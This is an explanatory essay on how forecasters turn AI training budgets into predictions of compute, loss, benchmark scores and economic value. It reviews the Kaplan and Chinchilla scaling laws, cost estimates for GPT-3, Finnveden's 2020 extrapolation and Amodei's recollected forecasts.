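# Forecasting AI capability and economic value from the size of training budgets

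## How a training budget becomes a forecast of capability and value

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large body of examples, which requires expensive computation. Dario Amodei worked on the GPT models at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he recalled that around 2019 and 2020 he and his colleagues measured how models improved at training costs of $1,000 or $10,000. They forecast that the same trends would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, and that models of that quality would have "huge implications for the economy".

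An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. From $10,000 to $100 million is four orders of magnitude, and from $1,000 to $10 billion is seven, which is a long way to extend any trend. Forecasters who attempt it go in four steps:

1. Dollars to training compute: how many arithmetic operations the budget buys. The evidence is chip prices and the speeds that engineers reach in practice.
2. Training compute to loss: how well the resulting model predicts text. The evidence is a series of smaller models, with a curve fitted to their results.
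3. Loss to benchmark scores: how well the model does on a fixed set of test tasks. Here forecasters compare the loss and the scores of existing models.
4. Benchmark scores to economic value. No standard curve exists for this, and forecasters mostly rely on judgement about what work a model with such scores could do.

Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a mistake about chip prices carries through to the forecast of economic value. Some steps shrink an error and others enlarge it. Two errors can also cancel, so a forecaster can get the outcome right for the wrong reasons. The chain also takes the budget as given, and whether any company will spend $10 billion on a model is a separate forecast.

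### Dollars to training compute

A training run is the computation that produces one model, from random starting values to the finished product. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It depends mainly on two quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, which training sets. Tokens are the pieces of text the model reads, each a word or part of a word; English text has roughly 1.4 tokens per word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used an approximation that most later forecasters adopted:

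training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Predicting a token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four. The approximation leaves out some operations that increase with the length of text the model reads at once, but these are a small share of the total in large models.

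OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying out gives about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

To price a training run, a forecaster needs to know how many operations a dollar buys. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden assumed 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. This is double the figure in the appendix to Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. He doubled it because he thought that transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, make good use of their chips. At his rate, $1,000 buys 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, $1 million buys 2.4 × 10²³ and $1 billion buys 2.4 × 10²⁶. GPT-3's training run would cost about $1.3 million at this rate and $2.6 million at Cotra's.

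The press repeated a higher estimate than either of these, $4.6 million for the run, which Li made in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), written for the cloud provider Lambda. Li assumed that one Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip of the time, performs 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need 355 years to finish the job. Lambda rented the chip out at $1.50 an hour, which gives only 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar.

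The research group Epoch AI later went through the discrepancy. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives $1.1 million for the same run and traces the gap to two assumptions:

- Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. Li's 28 trillion operations a second is a quarter of the V100's rated maximum of 112 trillion. Epoch AI assumed 35 percent.
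- The hourly price of the chip. Epoch AI spread the purchase price over two years of use and got $0.52 an hour. Li used a rental price, which includes the landlord's margin.

The price accounts for a factor of 2.9 and the utilisation for a factor of 1.4. Their product, about four, is nearly the whole gap.

Li's estimate is probably further from what OpenAI paid than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI treats cloud prices as an upper bound on a developer's own cost, and notes that in August 2022 Google gave customers who committed to three years a 55 percent discount off its list price, presumably still at a profit. But Epoch AI's own estimate leaves out electricity, which would have added around $167,000 for GPT-3, and it depends on which hardware price is used. When Epoch AI replaced the price of the V100 with the average trend for all graphics chips, the estimate fell to $700,000.

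| Estimate for GPT-3's final training run | FLOP per dollar | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average price trend for graphics chips | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | $0.7 million |
| Epoch AI, price of the V100 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million |
| Finnveden, general 2020 rate | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | $1.3 million |
| Li, cloud rental price | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ | $4.6 million |

All four rows cover only the computation for one final run, excluding experiments and staff. The highest figure is between six and seven times the lowest. That gap would be far too large for accounting, but it is less than one order of magnitude in a forecast that spans four to seven.

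Forecasts for later years also have to allow for cheaper chips. Epoch AI found that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a similar rate in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). He said the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3, so the cost roughly tripled each year. In these figures, the growth in compute comes far more from higher spending than from lower prices.

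### Training compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. If the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is the average of these errors over a large sample. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in nine would have a loss of ln 9, or about 2.2. No model can reach a loss of zero, because it would have to predict every token with certainty, and human writing is not fully predictable.

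Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls as a power law of training compute. This means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, which in their fit reduces it by about 11 percent. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the forecast is made by extending that line to larger amounts of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the line but wrote that it had to level off eventually.

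A good test of such a line is to fit it on small runs only, then train a much larger model to check the prediction. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports such a test on models of particle-physics data rather than language. The largest run used for the fit took 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The researchers then trained five bigger models, with up to 113 times that compute, and the fit predicted the loss of all five to within one percent. This is some of the cleanest evidence for the step, but it covers two orders of magnitude, and Amodei's claim requires the line to hold over at least four.

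Because the loss curve is shallow, a large error in the price estimates causes only a small error in the predicted loss. Suppose a forecaster overestimates the compute that a budget buys by a factor of 3.5, the gap between Finnveden's rate and Li's. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, the predicted loss is off by only about 6 percent. But when the forecaster instead estimates the budget required for a given loss, a 6 percent error in the loss curve becomes a 3.5-fold error in the budget. Forecasts of when a certain level of ability will become affordable rely on this second calculation, so they are more sensitive to error.

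### Loss to benchmark scores

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test tasks, such as exam questions or reading comprehension, on which researchers score models. These scores reflect what users want from a model more closely than loss does. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring improvement on "relevant language tasks", and warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. For his extrapolation, Finnveden had to assume that loss is a good proxy for benchmark scores, whatever mix of model size and data produced the loss. He called this the crucial assumption of his method.

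Fitting one curve from compute to loss and a second from loss to score has since become the usual procedure; *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it the traditional approach. Bhagia and colleagues measured its accuracy in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They fitted both curves on small models, then predicted the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They used loss on the test questions themselves rather than on general text. The predictions missed by 3.8 and 4.2 percentage points on average, but came within 2 points on four of the benchmarks, including the exam-style MMLU.

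In the same experiment, the first curve predicted too high a loss on both parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. This error made the second curve predict too low a score.

Bhagia and colleagues tried predicting scores directly from model size and data, without using loss as an intermediate step, and the average error rose above 30 points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites more successful work in which a simple two-parameter formula fits accuracy directly from training compute, provided that the models share one training recipe and already do better than chance on the task. The second condition is important because the abilities that forecasters most want to predict are often the ones at which current models still do no better than guessing.

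Part of the trouble is how benchmarks are scored. The same review points to Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation that accuracy on a multiple-choice question records only whether the model ranked the right option first. If a model doubles the probability it gives to the right answer, its loss reflects the improvement, but its score doesn't change if a wrong option is still slightly more probable. A further small improvement can then move the right option into first place, and the answer is marked correct.

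Training after the main phase causes a different problem. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of followed instructions or on people's preferences between answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can shift benchmark scores substantially without changing the compute used in the first phase. A forecaster can therefore get the compute and the loss right and still be far off on the score. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still described reliable prediction at this step as "a challenge".

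### Benchmark scores to economic value

The curves do not extend from benchmark scores to economic value, so Finnveden reasoned from examples. He thought a model with near-perfect scores on the 2020 benchmarks could quite easily be adapted to customer service, personal assistance and routine research support. He acknowledged that the link between scores and useful work was weak. Programs often beat a benchmark through statistical regularities its designers had overlooked, so a high score need not mean that the model can do the work the test resembles. Even if it can, an employer has to find it reliable enough and cheaper to run than the worker, and has to reorganise the work around it. Finnveden expected that this rollout could take years.

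"Economic gains" can also mean three different things, and Amodei touched on all of them in his remarks to the Council on Foreign Relations. He recalled predicting "billions of dollars of revenue", said that programmers would become more productive as long as some of the job still needed a human, and spoke of implications for the economy.

Developers' revenue, meaning what customers pay for the models, is the easiest measure of economic value to observe. It reflects what buyers expect to gain, or what they are willing to spend to find out, and it excludes any benefit to people who use a model for free.

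Users' productivity is how much more a person or firm produces in an hour with the model than without it. Measuring it requires a comparison, ideally an experiment that randomly assigns access to the model. A gain on one task may not improve a firm's results, for instance when the next stage of the work cannot keep pace.

National output, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), adds up the value that everyone in a country produces, so a large gain on a narrow set of tasks raises it only slightly. As a rough illustration, if a tool cuts costs by a quarter on work that makes up 4 percent of the economy's costs, it saves 1 percent of the total.

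Epoch AI puts US GDP in 2021 at $23.3 trillion, so a developer with $10 billion in annual sales would have revenue equal to about 0.04 percent of it. A forecast of billions in revenue can therefore come true without noticeably affecting national statistics.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast fairly requires a dated text, a quantity that can be measured later, and the condition under which the forecast was supposed to hold. Amodei's 2025 account of what he expected in 2019 and 2020 is a recollection, so checking it means going back to what the group wrote at the time. The same is true of his remark in a later interview with Patel that the technology had advanced "about as I expected", give or take a year or two.

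His 2023 interview with the venture-capital firm a16z is more useful. He said the most expensive models at the time cost about $100 million, within a factor of two. He expected models costing on the order of $1 billion in 2024 and several billion dollars, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025. These forecasts give amounts and dates, so one can score them after settling which costs they include. He also said that "if the scaling laws continue" there would be "a huge increase in capabilities". That forecast is conditional and doesn't specify how to measure capability, so almost any improvement would satisfy it.

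Finnveden estimated what it would cost to scale up GPT-3's methods at 2020 prices. If developers change their methods before they reach that budget, his estimate remains untested, even if the new methods produce good results. For the same reason, each step in the chain from budget to capability to value needs its own score.

It also matters whether a forecast is the forecaster's best guess or only an extrapolation. Epoch AI estimated when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion, or 1 percent of 2021 US GDP. Extending the historical trend gave 2032. The report's best guess was 2040, with a 90 percent range from 2033 to 2062, after adjustments for an expected slowdown in spending and for errors in the cost data.

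## The OpenAI scaling laws of 2020 and the prediction their authors recall

Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019, when models could barely produce a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that five years later models would earn billions of dollars in revenue, help people write code, converse like human beings and know as much as they do. He based these predictions on what people now call the scaling hypothesis, which holds that relatively simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when developers give them more computation and data.

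The hypothesis is much broader than a scaling law, which is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or compute grows. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws are therefore direct evidence about loss but only weak evidence about revenue.

Amodei described his confidence differently in early 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that when he first saw the scaling in 2019 it was "a 50/50 thing". He said his claim at the time was that success was much more likely than anyone else thought. That is compatible with what he said in 2025, but it is a weaker forecast. If someone gives an event an even chance and it happens, we learn little about their judgement.

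In the same interview he traced the idea to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed seven things that matter in training, including the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, and a training objective that keeps working at large scale. He describes the document as being about what makes models improve, and mentions no budgets or sales figures. The papers his group published in 2020 are easier to check than his account of this document.

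### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

Amodei is the last named author of the January 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which credits him with guidance throughout the project. The group trained its models on 96 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. They found a separate power law for each of three limits on training:

- With plenty of data and training time, loss falls as parameters^(−0.076). Doubling the size of the model cuts loss by about 5 percent.
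- With a large model and limited data, loss falls as tokens^(−0.095).
- With limited compute, divided between model size and data in the best way, loss falls as compute^(−0.050).

The third law predicts loss from the training budget. Kaplan and colleagues reported that it held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but much of that range consists of tiny models, so it is weaker support for extending the law by another four or five orders than its width suggests. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and training it for their standard run of about 131 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That costs about $5,000 at the rate Finnveden assumed for 2020, and close to $18,000 at Li's cloud price. A run eight orders of magnitude smaller costs a small fraction of a cent, and more than half the range lies below one dollar.

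These costs agree with Amodei's memory of models that cost $1,000 or $10,000, but the paper contains no economic forecast like the one he recalls. Kaplan and colleagues mention the economy only as an analogy. They warn that a smooth trend can hide changes in ability, just as smooth growth in the total economy hides the particular technologies behind it.

They were also careful about extrapolation. They had no solid theory for any of their laws, and wrote that without one it was difficult to know when to trust the laws. The case for extrapolating has always rested on how regular the trend looks, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason that loss follows a power law as unclear.

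### GPT-3 as the first large test

The first large test came in May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest used roughly 270 times the compute of the 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP run described above. Its loss departed only slightly from the line Kaplan and colleagues had drawn.

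This was a success for the scaling law because the group had published the line four months earlier. It extended the evidence from budgets of thousands of dollars to one of somewhere between $1 million and $5 million. At Finnveden's rate, the lowest budget in Amodei's forecast, $100 million, was still nearly two orders of magnitude larger.

Doubters at the time based their arguments on benchmarks more than on loss. One example was LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Bisk and colleagues, whom Brown and colleagues quote, observed that doubling model size had recently improved the score by only 1.5 percent. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76 percent, eight points above the previous record, and 86 percent when the prompt included a few solved examples. Some LAMBADA passages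 had leaked into the training data, but removing them changed the score by less than half a point.

Other results gave the doubters some support. Even with solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences or whether one sentence implies another.

The essayist Gwern, who had made the case for scaling in 2020, recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that most researchers first found GPT-3 disappointing for its size, and that opinion turned within half a year, after people had tried the model themselves. In 2022 he still considered scaling a minority view in the field. Gwern was a committed advocate of scaling, so this is one side's account. Some people outside Amodei's group were optimistic by early 2021. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021)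 records a discussion of GPT-3 in which several participants expected the trends to continue in much larger models.

OpenAI's researchers expressed doubts that Amodei's later account leaves out. Brown and colleagues, including Amodei, wrote that scaling up text prediction might eventually run into the limits of its training objective, or might already be doing so. They thought it would probably need to be combined with another method, and suggested learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning and training on images. They listed practical uses such as completing code, correcting grammar and improving search results, but warned that models of this size were expensive and inconvenient to run.

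So there is at least slight evidence, in a text with a known date, of the prediction that models would help with code. None of these papers forecasts revenue. Amodei's memory may still be right, because a technical paper is an unlikely place for a sales forecast, but the group's publications do not support his claim about revenue.

Revenue also depended on things that scaling curves don't cover, such as how the models would reach customers. Gwern was right that scaling would continue, but in 2022 he also predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later added a note calling this his most important wrong prediction. In his view, nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular ChatGPT, a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page, would become.

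### What a tenfold budget buys

A second paper from Amodei's group, by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, gives the compute law for language with GPT-3's results included:

loss = (compute / 3.47 × 10⁸)^(−0.048)

Compute here is in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The exponent is slightly smaller than the 0.050 from January 2020, so loss falls slightly more slowly as compute grows.

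Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, a cut of about 10 percent. For 100,000 times the compute, that factor applies five times, which multiplies loss by 0.575, a cut of about 42 percent.

The table shows the losses the formula gives for Amodei's budgets at Finnveden's 2020 rate. The last column gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce each loss.

| Cost of the final training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from the formula | Equally likely options |
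|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.45 | 11.6 |
| $10,000 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.19 | 8.9 |
| $1.3 million (GPT-3) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| $100 million | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| $1 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.26 | 3.5 |
| $10 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.13 | 3.1 |

A 10 percent cut in loss may be worth a great deal, even though it takes ten times the money. The first reason is that loss is an average per token. If a model's loss falls by 0.2, the probability it gives a typical 100-token passage rises by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

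The average loss also mixes easy tokens with hard ones. Much of what a model learns early, such as spelling and common facts, helps it predict a large share of tokens. Gwern pointed out that correct reasoning only rarely helps predict the next token. A model could therefore become much better at reasoning while its average loss hardly changed.

No model can remove all of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggested imagining that someone adds random tokens to every text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount. The important measure is how far a model's loss exceeds that unavoidable amount. If the unavoidable loss were 1.5, a model that went from 2.0 to 1.8 would cut its total loss by 10 percent but its removable loss by 40 percent.

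Henighan and colleagues found some evidence for this in images. They took models trained to generate images of 32 by 32 pixels and retrained them to classify images. Classification error kept falling as a power law with model size, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. They concluded that important information can lie in the "last few bits" of loss. Because the experiment used images, it supports the argument about language only by analogy.

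### The floor and the contradiction

The formula cannot hold forever, because a pure power law takes the loss towards zero as compute grows, and no model can reach zero. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives the mathematical reason, which is that a model's loss approaches the entropy of the text from above as the model improves. This entropy is the average uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor.

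A better formula adds a constant for this floor:

loss = floor + (constant / compute)^exponent

Henighan and colleagues fitted this form to images and video, where the curves visibly bent, so they could estimate the floor. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even with GPT-3's results. When the loss is far above the floor, the two formulas give almost the same line, so nobody in 2020 could tell from the data how much further the loss would fall before the line flattened.

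Kaplan and colleagues had found a more immediate problem, which is that two of their own laws eventually conflict. According to their results, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only about 1.8 times as many tokens, so data grows as compute^0.27. The best loss that a given amount of data permits falls as tokens^(−0.095), and therefore as compute^(−0.026) under this plan. Under the compute law, however, loss falls as compute^(−0.050), nearly twice as fast.

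On logarithmic axes, these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law gives a lower loss than the training data could support, so at least one of the formulas must fail at or before that point.

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that it could be ten times higher or lower. At Finnveden's rate, 10,000 petaflop-days cost $3.6 million, and the range is $360,000 to $36 million. The budgets of $100 million and more in Amodei's forecast are all above that range. The group therefore did not expect its published formulas to hold at those budgets, whatever it believed in private.

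They also guessed that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, at a loss of about 1.7. The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.73. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from somewhat different data, but if the guess was right, spending more than GPT-3 had cost would have gained very little.

Nine months later, Henighan and colleagues preferred another explanation. They suspected that larger models would eventually learn as much from each token as the data allowed, after which the compute line would bend and the best balance between model size and data might change. They also showed, using image models, that changing one exponent by 5 percent moved the crossing a long way. Even so, they wrote that their results strongly suggested data should grow more slowly than model size as budgets increased, a claim that turned out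 to be wrong.

### Chinchilla and the split between model size and data

Most developers followed the advice of 2020 and put their extra compute into parameters. By early 2022 the largest standard model had 530 billion parameters and had trained on 270 billion tokens, fewer than GPT-3. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested whether this was a good use of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

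1. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a clear minimum in between.
3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs.

The formula is:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

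N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest achievable loss, that of an ideal predictor. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The fit determines E, A, B, α and β.

If a developer increases only N, the second term shrinks towards zero but the third does not change, so the loss levels off above the floor. Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget C can shrink one term only by increasing the other. The loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. Substituting these into the formula gives a power law in compute plus a floor, the same form that Henighan and colleagues used for images.

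Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in 2020. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about three times larger on about three times as much data.

One reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and part of the improvement in loss comes only as it approaches its lowest value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every model and measured some of the losses partway through. Those losses were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. The other reason is that many of the 2020 models were small, with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best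 model size does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the advice to favour model size seems at odds with the original exponents, since the exponent for data (0.095) is larger than the one for parameters (0.076). Kaplan and colleagues justified the advice by observing, correctly, that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so it is better to stop training them early. However, they overestimated how far to apply this observation.

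To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as the lab's earlier model, Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

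Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and did worse on four. It also passed the score that 73 forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year early. Its loss on a set of Wikipedia articles was about 4 percent lower than Gopher's, but Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla might have seen more of that text in training, so the true gap could be smaller. If the figure is roughly right, a small difference in loss accompanied a substantial difference in scores.

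The new split also removes most of the contradiction of 2020. If data grows as compute^0.5, the best loss that the data permit falls as compute^(−0.0475), using the data exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured. This is almost as fast as the loss falls in their compute law, so the two curves cross far beyond any budget in Amodei's forecast. The limit that Kaplan and colleagues thought might be a property of language was largely a result of training on too little text.

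This correction meant that large training runs would need much more data. Raising compute 100,000-fold calls for about 22 times as many tokens under the 2020 split, and about 316 times as many under Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Forecasters who relied on the earlier paper had little reason to ask whether that much good text existed.

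Gwern drew a different conclusion from the same result, predicting in 2022 that parameter counts in standard models would stop rising for a while and that developers would train models of existing sizes more fully. This also made commercial sense, because smaller models cost less to run.

### How far the law has held

Chinchilla's training run took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 190 times the largest budget in the second of the three methods. The fits had put the best model size for that compute at 40 to 70 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, at the upper end of that range, did much better than a model four times larger. But Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two large runs to compare and no tests at intermediate scales. At Finnveden's rate, each of the two runs cost about $2.4 million, far below $100 million.

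The exact constants are less certain than the general result. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent with their third method and 0.462 to 0.534 with their second. The ranges do not overlap, and the third method's is very narrow for a few hundred training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data and challenged these confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size falls below the fitted trend at high compute, so even their own estimates of it might be too high. These differences are small over one order of magnitude of compute but grow with each further one.

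Beyond this scale, the evidence comes mainly from companies that sell models. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from much smaller runs. In 2026 Amodei told Patel that the scaling laws for the first phase of training "have continued going" and still brought gains. His statement is weaker evidence than a published curve would be, because he gave no loss figures and his company raises money on the expectation that larger models will be better.

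Loss has kept falling predictably in published results so far, as forecast, but the particular line fitted in 2020 has not held up. A developer who followed it used too much compute on adding parameters and got a higher loss than the same budget could have achieved. At very large budgets, the line errs in the other direction and predicts too low a loss, because it has no floor below which loss cannot fall. The two errors partly offset each other, but no one can calculate by how much at $1 billion or $10 billion without a reliable estimate of the floor for language.

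## Finnveden's 2020 extrapolation of GPT-3's benchmark scores

OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws predict a model's loss, which does not by itself give its test scores. Late that year, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden used the scores that Brown and colleagues had published for GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions to estimate how much compute and money a model of the same kind would need to score close to the maximum on the same tests. He also named some jobs that he thought such a model could do, and he later checked the score extrapolation twice.

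### From eight models to one curve

The scores were few-shot scores, meaning that the prompt held some solved examples before the question. Brown and colleagues had sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and factual questions. Finnveden first put them all on one scale:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Chance is the score a model would get by answering at random, or by always giving the most common answer. On a test with four options and a maximum of 100 percent, random answers would score 25 percent, so a model that gets 70 percent right has a normalised score of (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60 percent.

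The maximum involves some guesswork. Where researchers had measured human performance, Finnveden set the maximum about 5 percent above it. Researchers score translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Finnveden found no good data for translation and picked a maximum of 55.

Finnveden chose not to plot the scores against model size, as Brown and colleagues had, because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens. By the formulas of the time, this was far more than the small models could use efficiently and only just enough for the largest. The small models therefore did unusually well for their size, and a line through all eight would rise too slowly. By Chinchilla's later standard of 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3 should have trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so a line based on size would have been even more misleading than he thought.

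Using loss avoids this problem because it reflects both model size and data. Finnveden used the logarithm of loss. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a forecaster can relabel the loss axis in FLOP, parameters or dollars without changing the shape of the curve.

Finnveden's method depends on his assumption that models with the same loss get about the same scores. He expected scores to keep rising with compute much as before, even if loss began to level off near the floor below which it cannot fall.

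He then fitted two kinds of curve. One was a straight line. The other was an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which in its standard form is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here *x* measures how far the logarithm of loss has fallen, *m* is the value of *x* at which the score reaches 50 percent, and *k* sets the steepness. The curve runs from 0 to 100 percent, so *m* and *k* are the only free parameters. One would expect this shape from a model that starts by guessing, improves quickly, then slows down as it runs out of questions it can still learn to answer.

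The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line, and most of the categories were still in the middle. With noisy data, nobody can tell where the curve will bend without many points beyond the bend. Finnveden thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above 90 percent. His best guess was the S-curves, which he thought were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, but he called this "really just speculation".

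The last step was to convert loss into compute. Kaplan and colleagues had published two laws that contradicted each other at large scale. Finnveden used the one that predicts loss from model size and data, because he expected large models to learn all they could from a token the first time they trained on it. Under this law, the number of tokens grows as parameters^0.74, or compute^0.43. The other law gave compute^0.27. More than a year after Finnveden's extrapolation, Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper corrected the exponent to about 0.5, which is much closer to the one he used.

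He also indicated how large the error in this step might be. Under his law, the minimum compute needed to reach GPT-3's loss was a sixth of what OpenAI had used. A second set of constants from the same paper by Kaplan and colleagues would have raised his compute estimates by a factor of two to five.

### The three tasks that did not fit

Most categories improved at similar rates and in nearly straight lines. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a short description. Finnveden did not extend straight lines for any of the three, and he also left ANLI out of the sigmoid forecasts.

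On arithmetic and word-scrambling, scores did not improve with size among the smaller models, then rose sharply in larger ones. Finnveden thought this happened because the tasks are narrow, so a model that learns the method can apply it nearly every time. He saw these jumps as some evidence that other abilities might also appear suddenly, but weak evidence for tests that draw on a wide range of skills.

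Arithmetic also had 10 benchmarks, while the average category had about 4.5, so the arithmetic tasks made a simple average over all benchmarks turn sharply upwards at GPT-3. Finnveden instead gave each category equal weight, which removed most of the acceleration. The drawback is that a single test of word analogies then counts as much as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tasks.

A reader of the post offered another explanation for the jumps. GPT-3 receives text as tokens rather than separate digits or letters, so it has to infer what each token contains before it can add numbers or unscramble words. The reader predicted that a model given one digit at a time would improve smoothly and match GPT-3 at a much smaller size. If that is right, the sudden rise mostly reflects the input format and is weak evidence of how hard arithmetic is for a model to learn.

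ANLI is difficult for a different reason. Its creators built it in three rounds, each time training a transformer on the questions so far and then asking people to write new questions that would fool it. GPT-3 had only just begun to do better than chance on ANLI, so a fitted S-curve could have put the rest of the rise in scores almost anywhere.

### The price of near-maximum scores

Finnveden gave several figures for the cost of near-maximum scores, each with its own conditions.

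| Finnveden's judgement | Training compute | Cost of the final training run |
|---|---|---|
| Near-maximum scores are at least this far away | About 1,000 times GPT-3's | About $1 billion at 2020 prices |
| More likely than not, scaling alone gets there | 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's | $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices |
| The same, allowing for better software and for problems such as a shortage of data | About a tenth of that | $10 billion to $100 billion |
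| The same, with 5 to 10 years of cheaper hardware | No further change | $1 billion to $10 billion |

The $1 billion in the table's first row is the lowest plausible cost of near-maximum scores with the methods and chips of 2020. The same figure in the last row is the low end of the likely cost sometime between 2025 and 2030, when $1 billion would buy more compute and better methods would use it more efficiently.

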